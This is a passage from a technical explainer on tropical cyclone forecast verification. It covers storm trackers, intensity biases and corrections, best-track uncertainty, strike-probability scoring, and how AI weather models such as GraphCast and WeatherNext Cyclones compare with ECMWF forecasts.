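| Storms per year (88 observed) | 72 | 76 | 89 | 115 |
| Storm-days per year (776 observed) | 442 | 466 | 826 | 1,507 |
| Most common track length | 5 days | 6 days | 8 days | 12 days |

OWZ's storm count is almost perfect only because it misses about 21 real storms each year and finds about 22 false ones. TRACK has almost twice the observed number of storm-days, partly because it follows storms for longer. Half of its matched tracks begin at least four days before the first best-track entry. These early starts are useful for studying how storms form, but a verifier who compared lifetimes would record them as errors.

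The trackers disagreed about weak, short-lived storms. When any tracker found a storm with a central pressure below about 975 hPa, the other three found it too, and all of these storms were real. Combining the trackers did not make the detection of weak storms reliable. Accepting a storm found by any tracker raised the share of real storms detected to 92%, but it also raised the false alarm ratio to 42%. Accepting only storms found by all four lowered the false alarm ratio to about 6%, but it also lowered the share of real storms detected to about 65%.

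These trackers had to find storms without help, so the comparison mainly concerns detection rates, false alarms and genesis. Seeded trackers, which start from a known storm, can agree much more closely. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) applied a simple tracker, which locates storms from the 850-hPa wind alone, to GFS forecasts from May to November 2023. Its average position and intensity errors and its detection rate were almost the same as those of the operational tracker, which uses several variables and levels. But DeMaria's team had adjusted the simple tracker's settings by comparing its positions with the operational ones. The test also used only the GFS, so it is a less reliable guide to how the tracker performs on the four AI models they then evaluated, whose storms are weaker and broader.

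### Changing the tracker but not the network

Alet and colleagues compared two trackers for WeatherNext Cyclones over the 2025 season in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific, using the same neural network with both. The original tracker averaged each storm property over an area, while the September upgrade reads it at the centre. The upgrade noticeably improved the intensity forecasts and greatly improved the wind radius forecasts.

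According to kashif's page, the model ran live during the 2025 Atlantic season under the name FNV3. A verification of those live forecasts mixes two trackers, so a change in the results late in September could come from the tracker upgrade.

Two further tests used storms from 2023. They separate the benefit of training the network on best tracks from the benefit of the learned tracker, which reads the network's own storm maps:

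| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on position | Effect on intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network also learned from best tracks | TempestExtremes | slightly better from 5.25 to 7 days | negligible |
| The learned tracker replaced TempestExtremes | the network | slightly better at short lead times | consistently better |

Almost all of the improvement in intensity came from the second change. Google announced the paper in *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026), describing the model as "roughly a decade of meteorological progress". For intensity, these tests suggest that much of the gain came from a better way to obtain a storm's strength, rather than from better forecasts of the surrounding weather. Users benefit either way, but developers who want to improve the weather fields need to know where the gain came from.

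The learned tracker can place a storm's centre between grid points, and Alet's team say this is why its positions are better at short lead times. Restricting the centre to points on a 0.25° grid adds a rounding error of about 11 km. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so rounding would raise a forecast error of 20 km to 23 km, but an error of 100 km to only 100.6 km. This explains why the advantage fades as the forecast gets longer and its error grows.

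The score therefore depends on both the model and the tracker. To compare two weather models, a verifier should use the same tracker on both, and ideally repeat the comparison with a second tracker. A comparison of two complete forecasting systems can reasonably let each use its own tracker, but the result does not show which weather model is better.

### Why the wind comes out too low

A coarse grid blurs the narrow ring of strongest wind around the eye. A simple wind profile that DeMaria's team used can show by how much. If $V_m$ is the maximum wind and $r_m$ its distance from the centre, then

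$$V(r)=V_m\,\frac{r}{r_m}\quad(r\le r_m),\qquad V(r)=V_m\sqrt{\frac{r_m}{r}}\quad(r>r_m)$$

The table gives the highest average wind along any stretch of a line running outward from the centre. A 28 km stretch spans one cell of a 0.25° grid. The longer stretch is more realistic because a model needs several grid points to represent a feature properly.

| Distance from the centre to the strongest wind | True maximum | Highest average over 28 km | Highest average over 100 km |
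|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 100 knots | 90 knots | 74 knots |
| 20 km | 100 knots | 82 knots | 61 knots |

Compact storms lose the most wind, and many of the most intense storms are compact. Searching the grid more carefully cannot recover the missing wind. In Bourdin and colleagues' comparison, the sum of the squares of the storms' maximum winds was 54% to 64% too low in ERA5, whichever tracker they used. The storms were also too weak when measured by central pressure, but by less.

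The grid is only one cause of these errors. In DeMaria and colleagues' sample, ECMWF's forecasts were about 20 knots too weak at the start, and this bias stayed roughly constant. The AI models started from GFS analyses with a smaller bias, but after three days their intensity errors had grown to about 40 knots, and nearly all their forecasts were too weak. Their grid spacing did not change during the forecast, so it cannot explain the growth.

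DeMaria's team suspected that the AI models' storms weakened because of the double penalty combined with training on ERA5, whose storms are too weak. To test the effect of the double penalty, they moved an idealised storm by 15 km every six hours, about the rate at which the AI models' position errors grew. At each step they chose the strength and width that gave the lowest squared error against the storm before it moved. The storm became about as weak as those in the AI models, though it weakened more slowly at first, and the radius of its strongest winds roughly doubled in five days. The experiment shows that the double penalty could cause much of the weakening, but not that it did so in the actual models.

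### Correcting the intensity afterwards

Alet and colleagues compared two ways of estimating storm winds from the same GenCast forecast and tracks. One took the highest wind in the forecast fields, and the other estimated the wind from central pressure with their refitted Atkinson–Holliday relation. At lead times from one to seven days, the pressure method significantly reduced both the average intensity error and the tendency to forecast storms too weak.

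Refitting matters because the forecast pressure is also too high. If the grid raises a storm's central pressure from 950 to 965 hPa, the original constants give a wind of 78 knots instead of 94. New constants can correct the average error, but storms with the same pressure can still have different winds, depending on their size, latitude and speed of movement. A referee for Alet and colleagues' paper called the pressure-wind relation "simple albeit dated" and encouraged them to try newer ones.

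ECMWF's correction, AIFS-TC, uses much more information. Its inputs are the track and intensity from the AIFS forecast and the wind, temperature, humidity and height fields around the storm. One part uses decision trees to predict the intensity error from summary values, and another applies a neural network to the fields. Maier-Gerber and colleagues trained the system on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025.

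The correction changed the average wind bias from almost −29 knots to about −2 knots. It also cut the average intensity error by roughly a factor of three, to about 11 knots, which was statistically indistinguishable from the error of WeatherNext Cyclones. In cases of rapid intensification, the error fell from around 70 knots to about 23 knots. Some peaks were still too weak, so forecasts of the most dangerous storms can still be biased even when the average bias over all storms is near zero.

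Correcting AIFS's winds turned it from a very poor intensity model into one of the best without changing its weather forecast. A ranking based on the uncorrected winds would have been a poor measure of how useful its fields were for predicting intensity.

Forecasting centres also make a simpler adjustment. A full model run usually arrives too late for the next official forecast, so they take the previous run, usually six hours old, and shift its track and intensity to match the storm's current reported state. If the old run is 25 knots too weak now, they add 25 knots to its later values, though for some models they reduce the correction as lead time increases. In DeMaria and colleagues' evaluation, the adjusted AI forecasts had much smaller intensity errors than the original ones, although the samples differed. The adjusted forecasts were still worse than a baseline that used only climatology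 and persistence. Comparing one model's adjusted forecasts with another's original ones would be unfair.

### How accurate the best track is

The best track also contains errors. Landsea and Franklin (2013), in *How 'Good' are the Best Tracks?*, asked the National Hurricane Center specialists who compile the Atlantic record how large they thought its average errors were. Eleven people answered in 2010. Their average estimates were:

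| Storm | Position, with aircraft | Position, US landfall | Wind, satellite only | Wind, with aircraft | Wind, US landfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical storm | 41 km | 33 km | 12 knots | 8 knots | 8 knots |
| Hurricane, 64–95 knots | 28 km | 22 km | about 12 knots | about 8 knots | about 8 knots |
| Hurricane, 96 knots or more | 20 km | 15 km | 14 knots | 11 knots | 10 knots |

Position is most uncertain, at about 65 km, for tropical storms that only satellites observe. A strong hurricane with a clear eye is easier to locate, but its wind is harder to estimate. At night, analysts may have only infrared images, and the first daylight picture can show the centre far from where they had placed it. Forecasters at the Center call this the "sunrise surprise". The best track can correct the earlier positions, so it should be more accurate than those issued during the storm.

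Aircraft supply data for only about 30% of best-track times in the Atlantic and about 5% in the north-east Pacific. Most other oceans had no routine flights when Landsea and Franklin wrote, so the Atlantic estimates are probably too optimistic for much of the world.

These figures are opinions from a small group, but a different method gave similar results for wind. Torn and Snyder (2013), in *Uncertainty of Tropical Cyclone Best-Track Information*, studied Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms from 2000 to 2009. For times when an aircraft had measured a storm, they checked the satellite estimates made without that measurement. Most of these came from the Dvorak technique, which estimates a storm's strength from its cloud pattern. Landsea and Franklin report that the resulting errors were about 10 knots for tropical storms and 12 knots for hurricanes.

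The two studies agree less well on the overall average, which is about 7 knots in Torn and Snyder and 10 knots in the survey. The 7-knot average is hard to reconcile with the 9 knots that Torn and Snyder assign even when aircraft data are available.

Two analysts who apply the Dvorak technique to the same clouds tend to reach similar intensity estimates, so their agreement does not prove that the estimates are accurate. Torn and Snyder (2012) found that the spread among satellite estimates helped to predict their error only when the estimates included microwave measurements as well as Dvorak ones.

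Pressure is not always an independent check on wind. Since 2010, the National Hurricane Center has also used a pressure–wind relation to obtain central pressure from the best-track wind for storms without aircraft data. If that wind is too high, the pressure will tend to be too low, so a single error in the record may make a forecast appear wrong in both wind and pressure.

The record is least accurate for storm size. When only satellites observe the storm, the survey gives an average error in the radius of 34-knot winds of about 74 km, nearly half the typical radius for a tropical storm. When aircraft also observe it, the error is about 56 km.

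### What an uncertain record does to a score

If the forecast error and the best-track error are independent, they combine as the rounding errors did. With $e$ for the true forecast error and $b$ for the best-track error, both as root-mean-square values, the measured error is

$$m=\sqrt{e^2+b^2}$$

Errors in the best track make forecast improvements look smaller than they are. If the true intensity error falls from 12 to 6 knots and the best-track error is 10 knots, the measured error falls from 15.6 to 11.7 knots, so a 50% improvement looks like 25%. A US programme to improve hurricane forecasts had aimed to halve the errors, and Torn and Snyder warned that it would be difficult to tell whether forecasters had done so.

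The formula can also fail when the forecast and the record share errors. Landsea and Franklin found that the average 24-hour intensity error of the Center's official forecasts was about 10 knots, the same as their estimate of the error in the record. If the two errors were independent, the forecasts would have to be almost perfect. A more likely explanation is that forecasters and best-track analysts use many of the same satellite estimates. If an estimate is 10 knots too high, both the forecast and the record may be too high, and the error they share cancels out when they are compared.

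An AI model trained on best tracks can also learn habits that the analysts repeat from year to year, and so score better against best tracks than an equally good model that has not learned those habits.

Landsea and Franklin did not expect position uncertainty to make forecast progress hard to measure, except perhaps at 24 hours, when the average track error was about 93 km. In 2025 the Center's average error in the Atlantic was nearly as low at 48 hours, at 99 km, so the uncertainty now matters about a day further into the forecast.

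### One-minute winds, ten-minute winds and different agencies

US agencies define a storm's maximum wind as a one-minute average, while the World Meteorological Organization's standard is ten minutes. The one-minute maximum is higher because short gusts raise a shorter average more. Bourdin and colleagues divided one-minute winds by 1.12 to convert them, which turns 100 knots into 89. The right factor is uncertain, and a factor of 1.07 would give 93 knots. If 1.12 is right, skipping the conversion would make a perfect forecast of a 100-knot storm appear 11 knots wrong, an error as large as the average for ECMWF's corrected system.

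Pressure has no averaging period, so it avoids this problem, but agencies can still disagree widely about it. *MODIS Thermal Infrared Sounding (MOTIS)* (2026) estimates central pressure from the warmth of a storm's core. For Cyclone Winston, which struck Fiji in 2016, it found a storm 43 hPa weaker than in the official best track from the warning centre at Nadi. Four other satellite estimates, from 913 to 936 hPa, were closer to the new method's estimate than to the best track. The method could reduce the uncertainty of Atlantic best tracks by about half when a storm has a clear eye but no aircraft data.

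Agencies also start their records at different stages of a storm's life. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for tropical cyclone forecasts, describes the first recorded position as very uncertain and inconsistent. Seasonal and climate studies therefore often start each storm when its wind first reaches 35 knots. This makes records easier to compare but removes the storm's early life from the evaluation.

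Several agencies forecast and record the same storms in the north-west Pacific. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), which introduced the AI model Aurora, compared Aurora's forecasts for this region with official forecasts from the United States, Taiwan, China, Japan and South Korea, using IBTrACS as the reference. IBTrACS holds a separate record from each agency, so a verifier still has to choose one. An agency's forecasts are likely to score better against its own record, because the same staff and methods often produce both.

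Many researchers use only the US values, which cover every ocean and have one definition of wind. *Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Representation in JRA-3Q over ERA5* (2026) selected its storms this way, and found that other sources gave similar results with slightly more false alarms. Alet and colleagues also evaluated WeatherNext Cyclones against US values. For training, they added a wind value from other agencies, using a fitted straight line to convert each agency's winds to the US scale. A referee asked them to discuss how relying on US values affected data quality outside the US forecast areas. Using one agency's values removes differences in definition, but the values are still less certain for storms with few observations than for Atlantic storms.

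IBTrACS sometimes lacks a wind radius for one quadrant of a storm even though the maximum wind suggests there should be one. Treating the gap as zero would give a correct forecast of 150 km an error of 150 km. When Alet's team scored forecasts of where strong winds would occur, they marked as unknown every place the missing quadrant might have covered, unless another quadrant's data showed strong winds there. They did not report scores for the radius of maximum wind because the record had too few values for firm conclusions.

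### Using an analysis as the truth

A verifier can avoid some of these problems by running the same tracker on the forecast and on an analysis, so that both tracks use the same definition of a centre and the same grid. This is the only practical choice for most extratropical storms, because no warning centre compiles best tracks for them, and Froude's team did it for that reason.

The choice of reference record can reverse which of two tropical cyclone intensity forecasts has the smaller error. If a storm has winds of 100 knots in the best track but 80 in the analysis, a forecast of 80 knots has no error when measured against the analysis, and a forecast of 100 has an error of 20 knots. Measured against the best track, the errors are swapped. An AI model trained to reproduce analyses will look much better when measured against the analysis, and a high-resolution hurricane model will look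 worse.

An analysis can also favour the model used to make it. Where observations are sparse, the analysis stays close to that model's short forecast, so a storm that the model places too far west may also be too far west in the analysis. The effect is strongest early in the forecast. Scoring each model against its own analysis gives every model this advantage, but the models are then scored against different references. For tropical cyclones, a best track is usually the better reference for position and intensity, while an analysis is useful for the surrounding fields that a best track does not contain.

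### How large a difference has to be

The formula for independent errors gives the size of the effects on measured position error. The first two rows apply to storms near the equator, and the third uses Landsea and Franklin's overall best-track uncertainty of about 37 km.

| Source of error | Added to a true error of 100 km | Added to a true error of 300 km |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the centre to a 0.25° grid | less than 1 km | less than 1 km |
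| Rounding the centre to a 1° grid | 10 km | 3 km |
| Uncertainty of the best track | 7 km | 2 km |

If two systems have errors near 100 km, a difference of less than about 10 km between them could come entirely from different grids or different references. If their errors are near 300 km, a difference of more than about 5 km is too large for these effects alone, as long as both trackers followed the right storm and the cases are the same.

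The gap in intensity error needed to show that one system is better depends on what else differs between them. If one uses one-minute winds and the other ten-minute winds, a gap of up to about 11% of the wind speed may reflect only that difference. If one uses the highest wind on a coarse grid and the other a corrected wind, even a gap of 20 to 30 knots does not show which weather model is better.

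When both systems use the same tracker, wind definition, best track and cases, an error in the record shifts both biases equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The difference between their average absolute errors can change. If a storm's recorded wind is 70 knots but its true wind was 80, a forecast of 60 scores better than one of 90, even though 90 was closer to the true wind. Such errors partly average out over many storms, unless analysts make the same error repeatedly.

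The number of storms is then the main limit on how small a difference between two systems can be detected. If the difference between their intensity errors varies from storm to storm with a standard deviation of 10 knots, the average over 25 independent storms has a standard error of 2 knots. The average difference would have to be about 4 knots to stand out clearly, or about 2 knots with 100 storms.

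The same limit applies to long-range track forecasts. DeMaria and colleagues found that at four days and beyond, GraphCast's position errors were up to 13% smaller than those of ECMWF's main forecast. With errors of around 300 km at five days, that is a gap of roughly 40 km, far more than the grid or uncertainty in the best track would normally produce. The difference was still not statistically significant, and only a larger sample of storms could have shown whether GraphCast was better.

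## How can forecast tracks be turned into probabilities and scored at fixed places?

People in a coastal town want to know how likely a storm is to reach them. An ensemble can supply the answer in four steps:

1. A tracker follows the storm in every ensemble member.
2. A program marks all the places that each member's storm reaches.
3. The fraction of members that reach a place becomes the forecast probability there.
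4. A verifier scores this map of probabilities against a map of the places that the real storm reached.

The first two steps follow the storm, and the last two work at fixed places, so forecast storms don't have to be paired with real ones. If the ensemble misses a storm, the map shows low probabilities where the storm passed. If it predicts a storm that never occurs, the map shows high probabilities in places no storm reached. Both errors make the score worse. Storms that form during the forecast also count, provided the tracker can find new storms.

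Members that lose the storm still count in the total. If only 20 of 50 members keep the storm, and 15 of those bring it to the town, the probability is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Some other products count only the members that still have the storm. ECMWF's web charts do this when they show the probability that a storm will reach a given intensity category (Prates, 2013).

ECMWF described maps of this kind in 2002 and called the probability they show the *strike probability*. The usual alternative was to count how many members had strong winds at each grid point at a given time. If all 50 members predict violent winds but each puts them at a different point, no point has a probability above 2%. In forecasts of Cyclone Hary three days ahead, the grid-point probability of winds above 25 m/s was at most 20%, although at least half of the members had such winds somewhere around their own storm.

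### One town and 50 members

ECMWF defined a strike as the storm's centre passing within 65 nautical miles (120 km) of a place at any time in the next 120 hours. If 15 of 50 forecast tracks meet this definition for a town, its strike probability is 30%. Other definitions give different probabilities from the same tracks. The counts below are invented but typical of storms that move at 20 km/h and reach the area 72 hours into the forecast, give or take half a day.

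| Distance from the town | At hour 72 | At any time up to hour 72 | At any time in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km | 1 member (2%) | 4 (8%) | 8 (16%) |
| 120 km | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) | 15 (30%) |
| 240 km | 16 (32%) | 22 (44%) | 28 (56%) |

The probability for the same town ranges from 2% to 56%, so a strike probability means little without its distance and time window. Doubling the distance has a larger effect on the first column than on the last. A storm counts in the first column if it is inside the circle at hour 72, and doubling the radius quadruples the circle's area. It counts in the last column if its track crosses the circle at any time during the five days, and doubling the radius only doubles the circle's width.

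### A moment or a period

The first column gives *instantaneous* probabilities, the chance that the storm is near the town at a particular hour. The other two give *cumulative* probabilities, the chance that it comes near at any time up to a deadline. To compute a cumulative probability, the program has to count each member only once, because adding up the instantaneous probabilities for successive hours would count a slow storm many times.

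Many timing errors have little or no effect on cumulative probabilities. Suppose every ensemble member moves the hypothetical hurricane, which starts 720 km from a town and approaches at 20 km/h, at only 18 km/h. At hour 32 the real centre is 80 km from the town and the forecast centre is 144 km away. With a limit of 120 km, the instantaneous probability at the town is zero, so the forecast misses the strike. Places farther out to sea, near the forecast centre but no longer near the real one, get a false alarm, so the forecast again incurs the double penalty. The cumulative probability at the town for the first 36 hours is correct at 100%, because the real centre comes within 120 km at hour 30 and the forecast centre does so just after hour 33.

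Whether a timing error counts against a forecast on a cumulative map depends on when the map's window ends. A map that ended at hour 32 would still record a miss. With a five-day window, a forecast could bring the storm two days late and get full credit, although the town would have prepared on the wrong schedule. Titley, Bowyer and Cloke (2020), in *A global evaluation of multi-model ensemble tropical cyclone track probability forecasts*, therefore evaluate the chance of a strike both within seven days and in each 24-hour period.

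### Scoring the probabilities

The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of a probability forecast. If $p_i$ is the probability at place $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the storm came and 0 if it did not, and $w_i$ is the area weight, then

$$\text{BS}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(p_i-o_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the storm comes and 0.09 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 30%, this forecast averages 0.21, while a forecast of 0% averages 0.30 and a forecast of 50% averages 0.25. Forecasters can therefore expect their best score when they give the probability they believe.

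Verifiers usually turn the result into a skill score, as they do with position errors. The baseline is often the event's long-term frequency. A baseline matters for cyclones because they are rare. When Price and colleagues tracked cyclones in the ERA5 analyses for 2019, they found an average of 1.51 at any one time. On a map with cells one degree wide, the cells containing centres therefore covered less than one part in 25,000 of the globe, and a forecast of zero everywhere would have a Brier score below 0.00004. Price and colleagues use a single frequency for the whole globe as their baseline, so a map could beat it slightly just by ruling out cyclones in places such as Siberia.

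A single storm can't show whether a probability was right. In 2017, ECMWF's forecast of 30 July gave the coast around Tokyo a 30% chance of a strike by the storm Noru. The forecast two days later gave less than 10%. The weakening storm then crossed central Japan, but either forecast could have come from a reliable system.

A *reliability diagram* groups many forecasts by probability, usually in steps of 10%, and plots how often the event occurred in each group against the forecast probability. If storms came in 30% of the cases with a forecast of about 30%, that point lies on the diagonal. If events given high probabilities occur less often than forecast, the forecasts are overconfident. Reliability is not enough, because a forecaster who always gave the long-term frequency would be perfectly reliable but no help in deciding when to act.

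The *relative operating characteristic*, or ROC, tests whether the forecasts separate strikes from non-strikes. For each probability threshold, the verifier plots the share of strikes that the forecasts caught against the share of non-strikes that drew a false alarm. The area under the curve is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. When strikes are rare, the second share can be very small even if most warnings are false. With 60 hits, 140 false alarms and 99,800 correct negatives, 70% of the warnings were false, but only 0.14% of non-strikes drew a false alarm.

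### What the forecast is worth to someone who must decide

Suppose preparing for a storm costs $C$, and being caught unprepared causes a loss $L$. If preparing prevents the whole loss, it pays on average whenever the probability of a strike exceeds the *cost-loss ratio*, $C/L$. *Relative economic value* (REV) measures how much of the possible saving a forecast delivers:

$$\text{REV}=\frac{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

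Each $E$ is an average expense. The baseline user knows only the long-term frequency, so this user either always prepares or never does, whichever is cheaper. The user with perfect forecasts prepares only when a storm is coming.

Suppose storms strike on 10 of 100 occasions, preparing costs 20 and an unprepared strike costs 100. Never preparing costs 1,000, always preparing costs 2,000, and preparing only for the ten strikes, as perfect forecasts would allow, costs 200. A user who acts on the ensemble prepares 20 times, catches eight strikes and misses two, and so spends $20\times20+2\times100=600$. The ensemble's value is its saving over never preparing, divided by the saving from perfect forecasts, or $(1000-600)/(1000-200)=0.5$. If preparing costs 50 instead, the same warnings bring the total to 1,200, which is worse than never preparing. A user with that cost should wait for a higher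 probability before preparing.

Price and colleagues object that the Brier score gives much of its weight to decisions that hardly matter in practice, because people often prepare for a disaster even when its probability is low. Suppose the true chance of a strike is 2%. A forecast of zero has an expected Brier score of 0.0200 and a forecast of 2% has one of 0.0196, so the scores differ by only 2%. Yet a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 would halve their expected expense by preparing.

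In their published results, Price's team try every probability threshold for each cost-loss ratio and report the highest value. This estimates what users could gain if someone first corrected the probabilities. The reported value cannot fall below zero, because the thresholds include always preparing and never preparing. It also does not penalise an ensemble that gives a 60% probability to events that happen 40% of the time, so reliability must be tested separately.

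REV also assumes that people act on probabilities, and many forecasting services do not yet use them. WMO's *Beyond the Cone* reports preliminary results from a survey of 78 countries, in which only 43% of respondents used probabilistic forecasts operationally.

### A score that stays with the storm

The *energy score* judges the ensemble's predicted positions without a map of fixed places. It extends the CRPS from single numbers to positions. If $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$ are the storm's positions in two randomly chosen members and $\mathbf{y}$ is its real position, then

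$$\text{ES}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\rVert$$

As in the CRPS, the second term lowers the score when the members are spread out. If half the members are 100 km to the left of the storm and half are 100 km to the right, their average distance from the storm is 100 km, the second term subtracts 50 km and the score is 50 km. If all the members are 100 km to the left, the second term is zero and the score is 100 km.

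The energy score depends on how far a forecast missed. On a 120 km strike map, a town's score is the same whether every member takes the storm past it at 200 km or 2,000 km, but the energy score would be far worse for the larger miss.

The map can still be scored when too many members lose the storm for the energy score to be computed. Alet and colleagues apply their 30% existence threshold to the energy score as well. Suppose 14 of 50 members keep the storm and all 14 bring it over the town. The strike probability is 28%, and the verifier can score it whether or not the storm comes. The energy score is undefined because 28% is below the threshold, so the case is left out of the energy-score results.

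### Results from the strike-probability maps

ECMWF's first strike probability maps were overconfident. In 86 ensemble forecasts of 17 cyclones from autumn 2001, places given a 95% strike probability were struck only 60% of the time. ECMWF suspected that the ensemble members spread out too little early in the forecast. The maps came from a seeded tracker, so they did not test forecasts of genesis.

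Later maps used the same 120 km distance but longer time windows. In a comparison of seven-day strike probabilities for 2020, ECMWF found that its own ensemble and those of the Met Office and the US were all overconfident. The US ensemble was the least reliable, but it had the largest area under the ROC curve, at 0.917, compared with 0.909 for ECMWF and 0.902 for the Met Office. These results are compatible because the ROC depends only on whether places that were struck had higher probabilities than places that were not, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

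The rules for including cases also affect reliability. Titley and colleagues found better reliability for the same three systems over two years. ECMWF points out that they excluded tropical depressions and stopped counting strikes after the observed storm was last at tropical-storm strength. If a forecast continued a storm for too long, the extra days could not count as false alarms.

Price and colleagues used free tracking, which also tests forecasts of genesis and decay. They divided the globe into 1° cells and took the probability of a cyclone in each cell at a given time as the fraction of ensemble members with a cyclone centre there. For a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, GenCast's relative economic value (REV) in 2019 was 11% higher than ECMWF's at one day, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five days. These percentages are relative gains, so a rise in REV from 0.1 to 0.2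 would count as 100%.

Price's team scored GenCast against cyclones tracked in ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble against cyclones tracked in ECMWF's operational analyses, which contained 23% more cyclones. They argue that REV accounts for the difference in frequency, but it does not account for the possibility that the extra cyclones were weak and harder to predict. Their second test is more convincing. They also scored GenCast against the operational analyses, which put it at a disadvantage, and it still did better than ECMWF's ensemble beyond the first day.

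Alet and colleagues found that track probabilities from FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model, had a higher REV than GenCast's at almost every cost-loss ratio for which either model was useful, especially at low ratios and longer lead times.

### Probabilities of 34-, 50- and 64-knot winds

A storm's winds can reach a town that its centre misses. WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts wind radii, so a program can mark the area of 34-, 50- or 64-knot winds around each ensemble member's storm and count how many of these areas cover each place. Alet and colleagues scored the resulting wind maps and the track maps at 3, 5, 7 and 10 days, in instantaneous and cumulative form, without pairing the models.

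WeatherNext Cyclones had a substantially higher REV than ECMWF's ensemble at many lead times, for both tracks and winds. Its wind probabilities were more reliable than ECMWF's, and its track probabilities were more reliable than those of both ECMWF and GenCast, which does not forecast wind radii. The comparison favoured ECMWF in one respect, because it treated the ensemble as available six hours after the start time, when forecasters usually wait about twelve.

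The wind comparison also favours WeatherNext Cyclones because the network was trained on the same kind of best-track wind radii that the verifiers used as the truth. ECMWF's wind radii come from its model's winds, and in 2020 its main forecast made storms too small at all three wind speeds. If its ensemble had a similar bias, some of the gap in the wind results comes from errors in storm size rather than position. Track probabilities do not depend on storm size, so WeatherNext Cyclones' better results for them are separate evidence of an improvement.

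Where the record lacks a wind radius, Alet's team mark as unknown a quarter-circle slightly larger than any recorded since 1980. Its radius is 1,500 km for 34-knot winds, 750 km for 50-knot winds and 600 km for 64-knot winds. This avoids false penalties but loses a lot of data. One missing 34-knot radius can leave nearly 1.8 million square kilometres marked as unknown, about 36 times the area of a quadrant with a radius of 250 km.

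They also scored a version with 1,000 members. The larger ensemble matters most to users who act on small risks. If the true chance of a strike on a town is 1%, about 60% of 50-member ensembles will contain no strike there, and the map will show a probability of zero. With 1,000 members that would almost never happen.

### Trackers, cell sizes and hidden causes

Tracking errors carry over into the probabilities. If the tracker loses a storm in ten of 50 members, the strike probability can be up to 20 percentage points too low. A free tracker can also produce false alarms. ECMWF warns that its cyclone-activity charts may show a high-latitude low with some warm air at its centre as a tropical cyclone. A single bad track affects an ensemble less than a single forecast. In February 2020, the tracker jumped from the weakening Cyclone Ferdinand to the strengthening Cyclone Esther in ECMWF's main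 forecast, but the ensemble probabilities did not have the same problem.

Results for different cell sizes are not comparable. Price and colleagues chose 1° cells because their width at the equator, 111 km, is close to the usual strike distance of 120 km. But 120 km is a radius, and a circle of that size has nearly four times the area of the cell. The cells also have hard edges, so a forecast centre 10 km from the real one counts as both a miss and a false alarm if the two are in neighbouring cells.

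A map with thousands of cells can make it seem that there is more evidence than there is, because one storm affects many neighbouring cells. Alet's team account for the similarity of forecasts made close together in time when they test for significance, but getting more independent cases requires more storms.

The map also doesn't show how strikes at different places are related. If two towns each have a strike probability of 30%, the chance that at least one is struck can range from 30% to 60%, depending on how many members strike both. An emergency manager with one set of supplies for both towns would need the original tracks to work this out.

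A developer trying to explain a missed forecast can't identify the cause from the instantaneous probability map alone. Suppose 34-knot winds reach a town at hour 72, when the map had given them a probability of zero there. The ensemble members may have taken the storm to one side of the town, brought it too late, made its wind field too small or lost it altogether. Any of these errors could produce the same zero.

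## Do the two kinds of score rank forecasting systems the same way?

Forecasting systems usually rank similarly on fixed-point scores and position errors, but often rank differently on intensity errors. The best evidence comes from systems that researchers have scored on both their weather fields and the storms within them.

### Agreement on position

Alet and colleagues compared WeatherNext Cyclones with ECMWF's ensemble both ways and expressed each result as a gain in lead time. If the older system's average position error reaches 300 km after four days and the newer system's reaches it after five, the gain is 24 hours. For the gridded fields, they used the CRPS to calculate the gain for each variable, height and lead time in 2023, and the average was 26.2 hours. For position, they measured how far each ensemble's average storm centre was from the best track in 2023 and 2024. At an error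 of 300 km, the gain was 27 hours, equivalent to a 100 km reduction in error.

Agreement on position makes sense because large-scale winds steer the storm. If a model's steering wind is wrong by 1 m/s in a constant direction, its storm drifts 86 km farther off course each day. A model with better large-scale winds should therefore place storms better, even if it makes them too weak. Large-scale forecasts and track forecasts have also improved together. Alet and colleagues cite estimates that physics-based forecasts of large-scale weather patterns have gained about a day of lead time per decade, and that the National Hurricane Center's track forecasts have improved at a similar rate.

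The closeness of 26.2 and 27 hours is still partly a coincidence. The field average includes variables that have little to do with steering, such as humidity and near-surface temperature. It also covers lead times of up to ten days, while the position figure comes from a single error level. The CRPS measures the whole ensemble against an analysis, while the position error measures only the ensemble's average track against the best track. The field scores cover the whole globe throughout 2023, but the position errors cover only cases in which both systems' forecasts still contained the storm.

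Good average scores can also hide failures in unusual situations. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) includes the case of Typhoon Khanun in 2023, for which it compares five-day tracks from warning centres, physics-based models and the AI model Pangu-Weather. Before a sharp turn, the steering currents may be weak or nearly cancel out, so a small wind error that hardly affects a global average can send the forecast storm in the wrong direction.

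### Disagreement on intensity

FGN, the version of the network that Alet and colleagues trained without best-track data, had almost the same general weather scores as WeatherNext Cyclones. The difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so a ranking by these field scores would have put the two systems level. Yet WeatherNext Cyclones predicted intensity far better, mainly because of its learned tracker.

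The same split appeared in early AI models. Earlier studies had found that AI models matched or beat physics-based ones on large-scale fields. DeMaria and colleagues evaluated Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and two versions of Nvidia's FourCastNet on more than 1,200 forecasts of northern hemisphere storms from May to November 2023. In the regions covered by the US hurricane centres, GraphCast's position errors were 15% smaller than those of the best operational model at four days and 28% smaller at five. But none of the four models had any skill in predicting intensity.

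DeMaria's team then added the four AI models to a *consensus*, an average of forecasts from several models. This reduced the consensus track error by 11% at five days but made the intensity forecasts worse at every lead time. These results are for the AI models of 2023, before developers had found good ways to correct their intensity forecasts.

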